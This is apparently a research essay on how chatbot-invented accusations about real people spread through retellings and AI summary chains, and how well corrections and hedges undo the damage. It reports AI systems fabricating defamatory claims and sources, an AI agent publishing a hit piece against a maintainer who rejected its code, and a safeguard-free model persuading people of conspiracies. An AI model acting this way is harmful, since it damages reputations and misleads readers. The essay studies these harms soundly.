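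Both calculations assume that each person hears the rumor only once, but the result changes if people hear it several times. Participants who read about a friend's father at the zoo, or an equivalent insider, passed on that kind of source 45 percent of the time. If everyone hears the rumor from two people, each person who gives such a source leads an average of 0.9 others to do the same, and the source gradually disappears. If they hear it from three people, the average is 1.35 and the source persists. A widely discussed rumor can therefore keep its insider source indefinitely.

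The experiments probably understate how often sources disappear, because the imaginary best friend always asked for a source, which many real listeners don't do, and because the researchers excluded 22 people who gave no identifiable source.

### When the source is a chatbot

Nobody has repeated these experiments with a chatbot as the source, so applying their results to chatbots is inference. Frederick Riehl got his story from ChatGPT, which had supposedly summarized a court complaint. If his business partner had retold it in the usual way, he would have kept the more impressive source, the complaint, and dropped ChatGPT, the only source that existed. The story would then have been that a legal complaint accused Mark Walters of embezzlement.

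People seldom add a credible source when they retell a rumor, but chatbots sometimes supply one along with the accusation. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) describes a 2023 case in which ChatGPT wrote that the legal scholar Jonathan Turley had been accused of groping students on a trip to Alaska, and cited a 2018 Washington Post article. There was no such article, trip or accusation. Someone who retold this as "the Washington Post reported it" would have shortened the chain by leaving out ChatGPT, just as people in Orléans shortened theirs, and would have sounded well informed.

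When someone retells a chatbot's claim, adding "ChatGPT told me" probably lowers belief only a little, judging by the small effects of AI labels on headlines and articles. The attribution is useful mainly because a skeptical listener can check the claim by asking ChatGPT the same question, and may get a different answer, as Walters and Riehl did the next day.

"I looked it up" may be more misleading. It suggests that the speaker consulted a record, so it resembles the top row of the table, where the speaker has direct access to someone who knows. Saying it about an ordinary rumor would be a risky lie, but someone who asked a chatbot can say it truthfully.

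The speaker may also give no source at all, which leaves the listener with only their trust in the speaker to go on.

Whether a person names the source of a claim may depend on how strongly they believe it. Altay and colleagues suggest that people attributing a rumor balance wanting to appear knowledgeable against wanting to avoid blame if it turns out to be false. On that view, someone who doubts a chatbot's accusation has more reason to mention the chatbot than someone who is convinced, because naming it helps them avoid blame. The retellings that sound most confident would then tend to leave out the warning that the claim came from a chatbot.

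### What summaries leave out

A retelling can also change the claim itself. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) had online workers shorten the abstracts of 16 medical papers in stages, from about 2,000 characters to 64. Each worker saw only the previous worker's summary. Other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the original, so the researchers could separate the effects of passing a text along from those of shortening it.

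The papers' conclusions lost the most accuracy. Summaries at the end of a chain represented them correctly about 25 percentage points less often than summaries of the same length written from the original. One paper had found that coffee drinkers were more likely to die during the study, but less likely once the analysis accounted for smoking and other differences. As the summaries became shorter, the workers lost track of this adjustment, and the last summary contradicted the paper.

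An accusation often has the same structure, with an alarming statement followed by a qualification that changes its meaning. If a summary of "A client sued her, and the judge threw the case out" stops at the comma, readers don't learn that the case was dismissed. The workers preserved more when they kept the original's key terms instead of paraphrasing, at least in the later stages. That gives some reason to think that quoting a hedge would help preserve it, although the researchers did not track hedges.

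AI models increasingly do this kind of summarizing. One model may condense a news report, another may rewrite it, and a person may see only the final version. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied such chains using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They gave the model a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, then gave the result to a fresh copy with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. A final step produced a version for a human reader. They ran each chain 100 times.

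One text was a 195-word news story, written for the experiment, about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in it, including names, dates, sums of money, quotations and hedges. On average, about nine remained after 100 steps of retelling, and most of the losses came in the first 20. The text shrank to about 50 words. The city's name remained in every chain. Half the hedges were gone after one step, and half the quotations after no more than three. The final step for human readers restored almost nothing.

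The figure for hedges deserves caution because the story contained only two. A councilman warned that the budget was "likely to increase", and the mayor was said to have "acknowledged concerns" about competing priorities. Unlike "allegedly", neither phrase expresses doubt about whether something happened. Models may give more weight to a warning that an accusation is unconfirmed than to a councilman's forecast, particularly if their developers have trained them to be careful about claims against people.

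People's names lasted only moderately well, with between a quarter and a half remaining at the end. When about 200 people read either the original story or a final version, only 1 percent of those who saw the final version could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan. He was a minor figure in a story about libraries. The name of someone a model has accused would probably last much longer, because that person is the subject of the accusation, as the city was the subject of the library story. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test that.

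### Toward moderate confidence

The library story suggests that claims become more certain as models pass them on. A larger experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara complicates this. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely tentative to absurdly confident. In the most confident version, weight loss was a "biological certainty" and doubt was "pure delusion". The researchers scored each text from 0 to 10 for assertiveness.

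The model brought all ten versions to much the same moderate confidence, however strong the evidence behind them was. They started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended close to 4.4. The four most hedged versions gained 0.5 to 1.8 points, while the five most confident lost 1.3 to 2.6.

For claims about people, the effect of repeated AI summaries would depend on how the original answer was worded. ChatGPT stated the accusation against Walters as fact, so a chain of summaries might have made it slightly more tentative, and the invention would have seemed more careful than it was. An answer full of warnings would become firmer, so a developer who trains a model to hedge would lose some of the benefit whenever another model summarizes its answers.

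On a seven-point scale, human readers rated the credibility of a hedged original at 3.78 and the version that came out of the chain at 4.42. For a confident original, the ratings were 3.42 and 4.31. Readers also said they would be more likely to share the final versions, by about a point for the hedged text and half a point for the confident one.

Readers may have had this preference partly because the originals were unnatural. Few people write that sweeteners "might be considered by some as potential substitutes", and a model would have improved such a sentence by rewriting it as ordinary prose. People who read the library story rated the final version as less informative, so the finding that readers trust relayed text more comes from the sweetener texts alone. It may not extend to an accusation that began with a single, natural "allegedly".

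Two further experiments examined what happens to differing views in retelling. In one, the original text attributed three views on data privacy to different groups of people. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three remained on average, and the text more often presented the subject as a set of impersonal factors. In the other, a text contained four arguments about a policy. The more persuasive arguments kept 25 percent of their content, while the weaker ones kept 14 percent. The gap was much smaller when each argument was retold separately.

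A model asked for the important parts of a story might also leave out the denial of an accusation, because "She denies it" is short, predictable and less striking than the accusation. It might equally keep the denial, since reports of accusations conventionally include one, and no experiment has settled which is more likely.

### A hedged accusation over three retellings

An invented example shows how the losses could combine. Suppose a firm is considering an accountant, Jane Doe, for a job, and one of its managers asks a chatbot about her. The chatbot has no source for its reply.

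| Stage | Wording | What the teller left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer | I'm not certain, but Jane Doe may have faced a lawsuit in 2019 over missing client funds. I found no court record of it. | |
| An AI tool summarizes the answer in a briefing note | Doe reportedly faced a 2019 lawsuit over missing client funds. | The search that found no record |
| The manager tells a colleague | I looked her up, and she had a lawsuit over client money. | "Reportedly", and the chatbot |
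| The colleague tells a partner in the firm | She's the accountant who took her clients' money. | The lawsuit, and so the chance that she won it |

No one in this chain lies outright, and each version sounds like a fair summary of the previous one. But the AI tool's "reportedly" changes the reason for doubt, even though it looks cautious. The chatbot had found nothing to support the claim, whereas "reportedly" implies that somebody had reported it.

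The measured rates give a rough idea of how likely such losses are. If each hedge has a 50 percent chance of surviving each retelling, it has a 12.5 percent chance of surviving three. The chatbot's answer contained three hedges ("I'm not certain", "may" and the missing court record). If tellers dropped them independently, there would be a 33 percent chance that at least one reached the partner. But a teller who drops one hedge is likely to drop the others too, which would bring the figure closer to 12.5 percent.

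For comparison, if people leave out a credible source 36.5 percent of the time, it has about a 26 percent chance of still being mentioned after three retellings. All of these figures are based on rates from stories about libraries, bears and serial killers, and on the assumption that people drop hedges about as often as Gemini did, which nobody has measured.

### Whether gossip between chatbots turns feral

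The accusation against Doe becomes blunter with each retelling. Krueger and Osler, two philosophers at the University of Exeter, argue that the distortion can be worse when chatbots pass claims to one another. They define gossip as talk between a speaker and a hearer about an absent person that goes beyond common knowledge and judges them against some norm, usually unfavorably. They don't think chatbots are conscious or have motives, but they argue that some chatbot output fits this definition, and that people may trust it more because companies design chatbots to seem friendly and personal.

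The main example is Kevin Roose, a technology reporter at the New York Times. In early 2023 he wrote about a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft soon restricted it. Over the following months, friends and readers sent Roose screenshots in which other companies' chatbots criticized him. Google's Gemini wrote that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". Meta's Llama 3 wrote several paragraphs about his failings and ended with "I hate Kevin Roose".

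Krueger and Osler favor the explanation that developers had collected articles about Sydney as training text, and that models learned from those articles to associate Roose with Sydney's downfall. As far as they know, no human commentator had made the same charges against him. They conclude that the hostility spread from one chatbot to another.

Krueger and Osler call such gossip feral because it escapes a limit on human gossip. People enjoy a juicy story, but one that is too far-fetched makes the listener doubt the teller, so human gossips have a reason to keep their stories plausible. Chatbots have no such reason, and Krueger and Osler expect gossip between them to become more exaggerated as it spreads.

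The Roose case is good evidence that coverage of a person can affect what several companies' models write about him, but weaker evidence that the models learned the criticisms from one another. So many people discussed Roose's article that some of them probably called it sensational, and the models could have learned the criticism from them. Some of the chatbots were also answering questions such as "How do you feel about Kevin Roose?", which assume that there is a feeling to report. People are also more likely to send a reporter a screenshot of an insult than of a bland reply.

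The relay experiments suggest that retelling tends to soften emotion rather than exaggerate it. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a social media post about leaving a job, each expressing a different emotion, and had an AI model judge which emotion was strongest at various points in the chain. After 100 steps, 94 percent of the angry posts still sounded mainly angry, but they had become less negative. Only 4 percent of the disgusted posts still expressed disgust, and most of the rest sounded hopeful. When the model rewrote the angry posts for a human reader, the share that still sounded angry fell to 59 percent. In a separate test, the two most emotional versions of a similar post lost more than three points of intensity on a seven-point scale.

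This does not refute Krueger and Osler, because the tasks differ. Gemini was passing on the important parts of a text about the author's own feelings, while the chatbots that criticized Roose were answering open questions from what they had learned in training. But a general tendency in models to make negative material harsher should have appeared in these chains, and the opposite happened.

A claim that someone stole from clients may do more damage as a calm sentence in a briefing note than as a rant, because a rant's tone gives readers a reason to distrust it. Few readers would take "I hate Kevin Roose" as a reliable assessment of his work, but Gemini's measured remark about sensationalism reads like the view of a fair-minded critic. The most confident sweetener texts also lost their extreme language in the chain, and readers found the confident text they saw more credible after the retelling.

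Krueger and Osler make a stronger case about the lack of checks. Riehl had doubts and telephoned Alan Gottlieb, and the story went no further. The models in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains received only a text and an instruction, and could not contact anyone or look anything up. A model with web access could check a claim before passing it on, but only if a developer or user had set it up to do so.

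The two philosophers also predict that users will exploit this by feeding gossip to chatbots in the hope that the chatbots spread it, according to the University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*. Such falsehoods would be planted rather than confabulated.

### From an invention to a citation

A claim can also travel from one AI system to another through the web. A person or a program publishes a model's invented claim, a search engine indexes the page, and another model retrieves it and cites it as a source. The second model is accurately summarizing a real page, so a reader who checks the link will find that the page supports the answer.

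A case in February 2026 followed the first part of this loop. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account named MJ Rathbun. He identified the account as an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

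How independently the agent acted is uncertain. According to The Decoder, the agent's anonymous operator later said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that the evidence available at the time could not rule out a human posing as an AI.

The technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute on February 13. Its article attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that material AI agents publish about people "can become part of a persistent public record". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had used a chatbot and that it had made up the quotations because his blog blocks AI tools from reading it. If so, the chatbot did much the same thing as ChatGPT had done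 with Riehl's link.

Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, gave a somewhat different account. According to 404 Media, he said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog for Shambaugh's own words. If so, the error was closer to misreading a source than to pure invention. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) acknowledged that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called their publication "a serious failure of our standards". 404 Media reports that the site removed the article the same day, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says it did so two days later.

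The false quotations did Shambaugh little obvious harm, since they expressed views close to his own. But they show how easily a chatbot's role as a source can be hidden from readers. The article attributed the sentences to Shambaugh's blog, so readers saw an established publication quoting him, with no indication that the quotations came from ChatGPT. An invented confession or insult would have carried the same authority. The error came to light quickly because Shambaugh read the article, knew what he had written and had a blog where he could object.

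The agent's own post may have affected Shambaugh's reputation more. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post instead of to his account. That estimate is the impression of someone closely involved, not a count. The post also shows that AI systems can write harshly about a named person, even though a chain of summaries tends to soften such language.

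Nobody has reported a chatbot citing the false quotations as Shambaugh's words, which would complete the loop. Reports of other cases stop at a similar point. Reddit users cited Google's results in posts about the supposed lawsuit against Wolf River Electric, and later searches could find those posts. A chatbot-written article about Dave Fanning reached MSN. To show that an AI answer drew on such a page, investigators would need dated records of the answer and its sources from before and after the page appeared, and outsiders seldom have those records.

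The loop is still plausible, because search-based systems already cite whatever pages they find. It would be stronger if several sites republished an article, because a person or model looking into the claim would keep finding the same respectable source. In simulations by Altay and colleagues, three exposures were enough to keep a credible attribution in circulation. Most invented claims will never enter the loop, because nobody publishes them.

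Removing the original page may not be enough once copies exist. When Shambaugh wrote on his blog about the false quotations, he linked to an archived copy of the article so readers could see them. His post explains that he never wrote those sentences, but the archived article still attributes them to him.

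## Whether a correction repairs a reputation

Scott Shambaugh could tell his own readers that the quotations were false, but he could not reach everyone who had already read them in Ars Technica. Most experiments on corrections leave this problem out because every participant sees the correction. The researchers then check whether the false claim still affects what people think. It usually does when the claim concerns the cause of an event, such as a fire. False claims about a person seem easier to correct, although the results conflict.

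### The warehouse fire

In the standard experiment, which dates from the 1980s, participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. They first learn that paint and gas cylinders in a closet caused it, and later that the closet was empty. They then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Many still mention the paint and gas, even when they remember the correction. They do so less often than people who saw no correction, but more often than people who never read about the paint and gas. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

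One explanation for why readers keep relying on a retracted claim is that they build a mental model of how the event happened. As Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Did he or didn’t he?*, retracting the cause of a fire leaves a gap in the model. Readers find the gap uncomfortable, so they go on using a complete but false account. A replacement cause should therefore help, and in some experiments the retracted claim no longer influenced participants who learned that the fire was arson. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, note that this explanation had lacked direct evidence, and present their own experiment with 435 people as support.

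The other main explanation concerns memory. People may recall a false claim automatically but need some effort to recall that it was withdrawn, according to *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020), a review of the research. Both explanations could be right. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-movement study, found that fictional news reports misled readers less when the correction reminded them of the original claim, which fits the memory explanation.

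Explaining where a falsehood came from seems to help less. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) presented the warehouse story to 365 Americans as a series of tweets. Some participants saw a plain correction, while others also learned that the false report had been an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. All three corrections reduced mentions of the paint and gas, but there was no evidence that adding either explanation worked better than the plain correction. A second experiment, which added a story about a van crash, gave the same result.

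For confabulated claims, it matters whether a correction includes a replacement cause or only an explanation of the error. Someone correcting the story about Brian Hood can say that he exposed the bribery scandal, which explains why his name appears in reports about it. Someone correcting the story about Mark Walters can only say that ChatGPT made up the embezzlement, which explains where the claim came from but doesn't replace it. However, nobody was trying to explain missing money before ChatGPT mentioned it, so the retraction may not leave much of a gap.

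### Retracted accusations against private people

Mickelberg and colleagues tested how an accusation and its retraction affect opinions of a person in three experiments, each with about 300 Americans. Participants read 27 statements about a fictitious man named John, supposedly from people who knew him. Most were neutral, such as "he likes to sing in the car." One group also read a serious accusation. Another read the same accusation and, six statements later, a line marked "RETRACTION" that denied it. A third group read a neutral statement instead. Everyone then rated how likable John was on a seven-point scale. His average rating was about 4.5 in the group that read no accusation. The table shows how much lower it was in the other two.

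| Accusation | Drop without a retraction | Drop after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| Cut down his neighbors' beloved tree | 0.69 | None (0.08 higher) |

Only the story about the dog left a drop in likability too large to attribute to chance. The same was true of people's answers to questions about John, such as whether he should be ashamed of himself. When the researchers pooled the three experiments, the estimated effect of a retracted accusation on likability was −0.13, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.09, which is compatible with some lasting dislike or none. For the two experiments that found no clear effect, the researchers also tested whether the remaining effect was negligible, and the results were inconclusive.

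The first two experiments agree more closely than their headline results suggest. In both, the retraction removed about four fifths of the drop in likability. The dog story initially lowered likability more, so the remaining fifth was larger and easier to detect. Judging by the reported margins of error, the researchers would have needed more than 400 people in each group, rather than 100, to detect a drop of 0.15 points reliably.

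Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, had earlier found that people could completely disregard a retracted accusation of domestic violence. Their participants read mostly neutral statements about a fictitious university student, and some read that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument. Once the researchers retracted this, it no longer affected how participants rated his character or predicted his behavior, even when his name suggested a cultural background that people stereotypically associate with domestic violence. The accusation may still have affected ratings of his face, a more indirect measure of impression, but the researchers describe that evidence as tentative.

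*Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?* (Greitemeyer and Sagioglou, 2015) reports two experiments in which official exoneration also restored credibility. Participants read that a university ethics committee wanted a psychologist to retract an article because he had reported inconclusive data. They rated his credibility on a scale from −5 to +5, and some then learned that the accusation was unfounded. In the second experiment, which had 358 participants and an invented psychologist, exoneration raised his average rating from 0.38 to 2.47. A psychologist with the same article and no accusation averaged 2.27.

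The researchers had expected the recovery to be incomplete. They suggest that participants found the exoneration credible and the accusation vague. They also note that participants were not asked to think of reasons why the psychologist might have cheated. In other experiments, thinking of reasons for a false belief made it harder to correct. A chatbot that supplies a motive along with an accusation may also make the accusation harder to correct, although the effect seems to be stronger when people think of the reasons themselves.

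### Refuted accusations against politicians

Experiments with false claims about politicians are less encouraging. *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler, 2018) describes one in which participants read a news article containing a false claim about a candidate. A correction eliminated their belief in the claim, but they still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen it. Emily Thorson, who ran the experiment, calls this lasting effect on attitudes a "belief echo". Her experiment separates belief from attitude more clearly than most studies do.

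Mickelberg and colleagues describe a version in which the false claim was that the candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon. The echo appeared only when the candidate belonged to the party that the participant opposed. Thorson's dissertation, *Belief Echoes* (2014), gives a broader account that distinguishes automatic echoes from deliberate ones. In an automatic echo, the accusation has a stronger emotional effect than its correction. In a deliberate echo, people accept that the claim is false but take its existence as a sign that other bad things about the candidate are true. The automatic echo appeared for candidates of either party, while the deliberate one was more likely when the claim fitted what people already thought.

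Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, found that false accusations still hurt impressions of candidates after being refuted, when people had few clues about the candidates' party. They showed Americans mock social media posts about 27 fictional candidates, and analyzed results from 437 people in one experiment and 517 in another. They based the accusations, which included bribery, embezzlement and sexual harassment, on false ones against real politicians. Each refutation appeared to come from a reputable news outlet and explained how the false story had arisen.

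Participants still rated these candidates lower than candidates whom nobody had accused. The gap was about half a standard deviation immediately afterwards. It fell to about a quarter within half an hour and was still there two days later. (These figures compare each person's own ratings, so they are not directly comparable with differences between groups.) Participants' party affiliation made no difference. When participants had to choose between two candidates, they also tended to avoid the one who had been falsely accused. Even a small remaining doubt can similarly decide an employer's choice between two closely matched applicants.

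Forgetting the refutation does not explain these results. Ratings were still lower when the researchers counted only candidates whose posts the participant had remembered correctly. After two days, however, people remembered accusations better than comparable neutral posts, but remembered refutations no better than neutral ones. A longer delay might therefore weaken a correction further.

### Why the results differ

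Prior suspicion is one possible reason. Many people distrust politicians, so an accusation of corruption fits what they already believe and may be harder to discard. Mickelberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a retracted psychiatric diagnosis still affected how people judged a hospital patient. They suggest that the diagnosis fitted existing prejudice about mental illness, whereas John belonged to no particular group. But Ecker and Rodricks used a name that evoked a stereotype and found no lasting effect on character ratings, so belonging to a distrusted group is not enough.

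Sample size probably explains part of the difference. Cohen and colleagues had more participants and compared each person's ratings of many candidates, which makes small effects easier to detect. If a retraction typically leaves a little damage, studies with about 100 people per group will often miss it.

Attention may also matter. John's readers spent several minutes on one man, while Cohen and colleagues' participants saw two posts about each of 27 people and may have been less able to revise each impression. If so, an employer researching a single applicant, like John's readers, may find it easier to disregard a retracted claim than someone scrolling through a feed.

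The gap explanation works less well for people than for fires. A fire must have a cause, but a person can behave badly for many reasons or not at all, so removing an accusation may leave nothing to explain. Mickelberg and colleagues tried to create a gap by adding a fact that fitted each accusation, such as John's dog needing treatment for a head injury. In advance tests, people thought the accusation about the tree fitted its accompanying fact best. If gaps were responsible, that accusation should have been the hardest to retract, but it left no detectable damage. The severity of the dog story seems a better explanation, although a single experiment can't establish that.

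Nearly all of these studies used fictitious targets, which limits what they show about real people but doesn't explain why their results differ. Participants had no reason to doubt a retraction from the people running the experiment. Readers of a retraction about Robby Starbuck might suspect that his lawyers had obtained it, and many of them already had an opinion of him. On the present evidence, a correction has a good chance of repairing most of the damage to a private person if readers see and believe it. Lasting harm is more likely for a politician or activist, or when the accusation is severe.

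### When a chatbot corrects itself

A chatbot could correct its own error in the same conversation. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested this with 120 people, who each talked for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated how much they believed it and kept chatting. A correction then came from Drew, from a second chatbot presented as an expert, or from a web page.

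On a seven-point scale, belief fell by similar amounts after Drew's own correction (2.79 points), the expert's (3.00) and the web page's (2.61). But participants rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when the correction came from the expert and 4.76 when it came from the web page. Ratings of Drew's expertise differed in much the same way. Several participants took self-correction as a sign of honesty. One participant who saw the expert's correction suspected that Drew had been friendly in order to hide its lies.

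The study had no uncorrected group, so it can't show how much of the fall in belief the corrections caused. It also doesn't show that self-correction left trust intact, because Sen and Lee compared ratings between groups rather than before and after the error. Participants who had confided more in Drew changed their minds more when Drew corrected itself, but not when the correction came from elsewhere. That result is a correlation within a group of about 33 people.

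Greater trust in a chatbot is not always desirable, because a reader who still trusts it after it invents and withdraws an accusation may be more inclined to believe its next invention. Corrections from all three sources seemed to lower belief about equally. This could help the person accused, since the correction may not need to come from the same chatbot, but the facts tested were about spinach and sleep, which people have little reason to defend.

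Corrections can also reverse beliefs that an AI has deliberately encouraged. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argue for conspiracy theories, and participants' belief in them rose. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and had another copy of the model rebut each false claim. Belief fell below its starting level. False beliefs from a chatbot are therefore not necessarily harder to correct than others, but this correction was thorough and came straight after the conversation.

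In both experiments, the researchers knew which statements were false and arranged the correction. A chatbot that has invented an accusation usually lacks that information. When Frederick Riehl told ChatGPT that Alan Gottlieb had denied the story, ChatGPT still treated the lawsuit as genuine in its next reply. A user can also persuade a chatbot to withdraw a true statement, so a retraction under pressure is weak evidence that the original claim was false.

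### Reaching the people who read the claim

Outside the laboratory, the effect of a correction depends on how many of the original readers see it. Suppose a correction removes 80 percent of the damage to a person's reputation among those who see it, roughly as in the first two experiments with John. If only one in ten of the original readers sees it, it removes 8 percent of the total damage. Better wording that removed all the damage among those readers would raise this only to 10 percent.

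A newspaper can print a correction where its regular readers may notice it. A chatbot's answer is private, so the person it describes has no list of readers to contact. The company may keep records of conversations, but it would have to search them for a false claim that could be worded in many ways. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could not find out whether anyone else had received the story about him. Someone who heard the claim from a colleague would not appear in the company's records.

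A public statement reaches more people, but it also introduces the accusation to people who had never heard it, and the denial itself can do damage. The statement may also come long after the claim, whereas John's readers saw the retraction within minutes. *Misinformation and Its Correction* describes a study of a rumor that US health care reform would create "death panels". After a week, people who had read a correction were no more likely to reject the rumor than people in a comparison group.

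According to the same review, corrections also work better when they come from a source that readers trust, especially one that would have benefited from the falsehood. The person accused has a motive to deny the claim, which may be why a denial from Wolf River Electric's chief executive allegedly failed to keep a customer. Google would have been more persuasive because admitting the error was against its interests.

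Correcting a chatbot normally affects only that conversation or, if the product remembers earlier chats, that user's later ones. The underlying model does not change, so it can give the next person the same answer. It can also repeat the accusation to a reader who has just accepted a correction, and repetition tends to make a claim seem truer.

### What happens when people report an error

ChatGPT users can flag a wrong answer, and OpenAI has used flagged conversations to test new models. This may reduce errors in general, but it does not guarantee a correction for the person described. People can also complain to the company directly or send a legal notice. Companies' responses have ranged from a filter on Hood's name to a settlement with Starbuck, but none is known to have included a correction sent to people who had already read the claims.

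The disputes on record give little reason to think that reporting an error reliably stops it. In the Wolf River, Munich and Keene disputes, Google's false statements reportedly continued after the complaints. But people whose complaints succeed have less reason to sue, so these cases overrepresent failures and cannot show how often reporting an error works.

Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that a company has fixed an error. The accusation against Walters did not recur the next day, although as far as the court papers show, nobody had reported it to OpenAI by then. If a model makes a false claim in 5 percent of its answers, and each answer is independent, there is a 60 percent chance that ten answers in a row will not contain it. An outsider would need 59 such answers in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen below 5 percent. Even then, the claim might return if someone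 phrased the question differently or the company released a new model.

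## Whether hedged wording lowers belief

A hedge reaches every first reader of a false claim, while a later correction may miss some of them. In experiments on ordinary factual answers, hedges make people less inclined to believe a chatbot, though the size of the effect varies widely. Hedges seem to work differently on accusations against people. Words such as "allegedly" make a report seem less trustworthy, yet people judge the accused almost as harshly as if the report were certain. Hedges are also useful only on the right claims, and models place them unreliably.

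### Hedges on factual answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Everyone could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers, and half of the answers they saw were wrong. One group saw no hedges. Two groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The fourth group saw no AI answers, so its agreement rate shows how often people reached the same answers without the AI.

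| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group makes this less clear. In the group that saw impersonal hedges, agreement fell significantly, from 84.7 percent for unhedged answers to 70.9 percent for hedged ones. In the first-person group, it fell from 79.5 to 73.4 percent, which could have been chance. First-person hedges may instead have lowered trust in the whole system, including its unhedged answers. One participant in that group called the system "very non-committal in its answers", and the group was less willing to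 use it, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such hedges.

The random hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong, but they probably made people more accurate because the system was right only half the time and people did better without it. Anything that made them rely on it less was likely to help. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. If the system had been right 95 percent of the time, the same hedges might have led people to reject good answers. A search may also help less with an accusation against a private person, because web pages seldom state that someone has never been sued.

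Hedges had a far larger effect in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which measured how often people relied on trivia answers that began with different phrases. They relied on 4 percent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent of those that began "I am certain it's". Even replacing "pretty sure" with "fairly sure" raised the figure from 52 to 68 percent. The hedge in the medical experiment may have had less effect because the longer answer that followed it, with links to sources, reassured people.

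Longer answers seem more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated their accuracy. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time, while readers' estimates were higher for it only 59 to 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent.

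In a further experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Readers' confidence rose as the wording became more certain. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. An invented biography or court complaint can run to several paragraphs, so a single "I'm not sure" at the top may do little to lower readers' belief in it.

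Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings in their data for which the two happened to match. In that subset, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, and nobody in the study used a system that hedged in this way. Participants also didn't get more of the multiple-choice questions right, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the correct one. That matters less for an accusation, since a reader who doubts it can ignore it.

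### Confidence labels and percentages

A company can also display a model's confidence outside the text of the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such displays with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each saw a screenshot of one question and answer, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100.

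Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, given as a text label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85 or 30 percent) or a sentence about how far sources agreed. People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average on a five-point scale. Those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62, still well above the middle of the scale. The format made no detectable difference to these ratings. Participants rated right answers only about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, which suggests that most of them could not judge the answers for themselves.

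After the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust, while correctness had a very large effect. Errors damaged trust more when the chatbot had shown high confidence. Companies therefore have some reason not to overstate a model's confidence, but only if users discover the errors.

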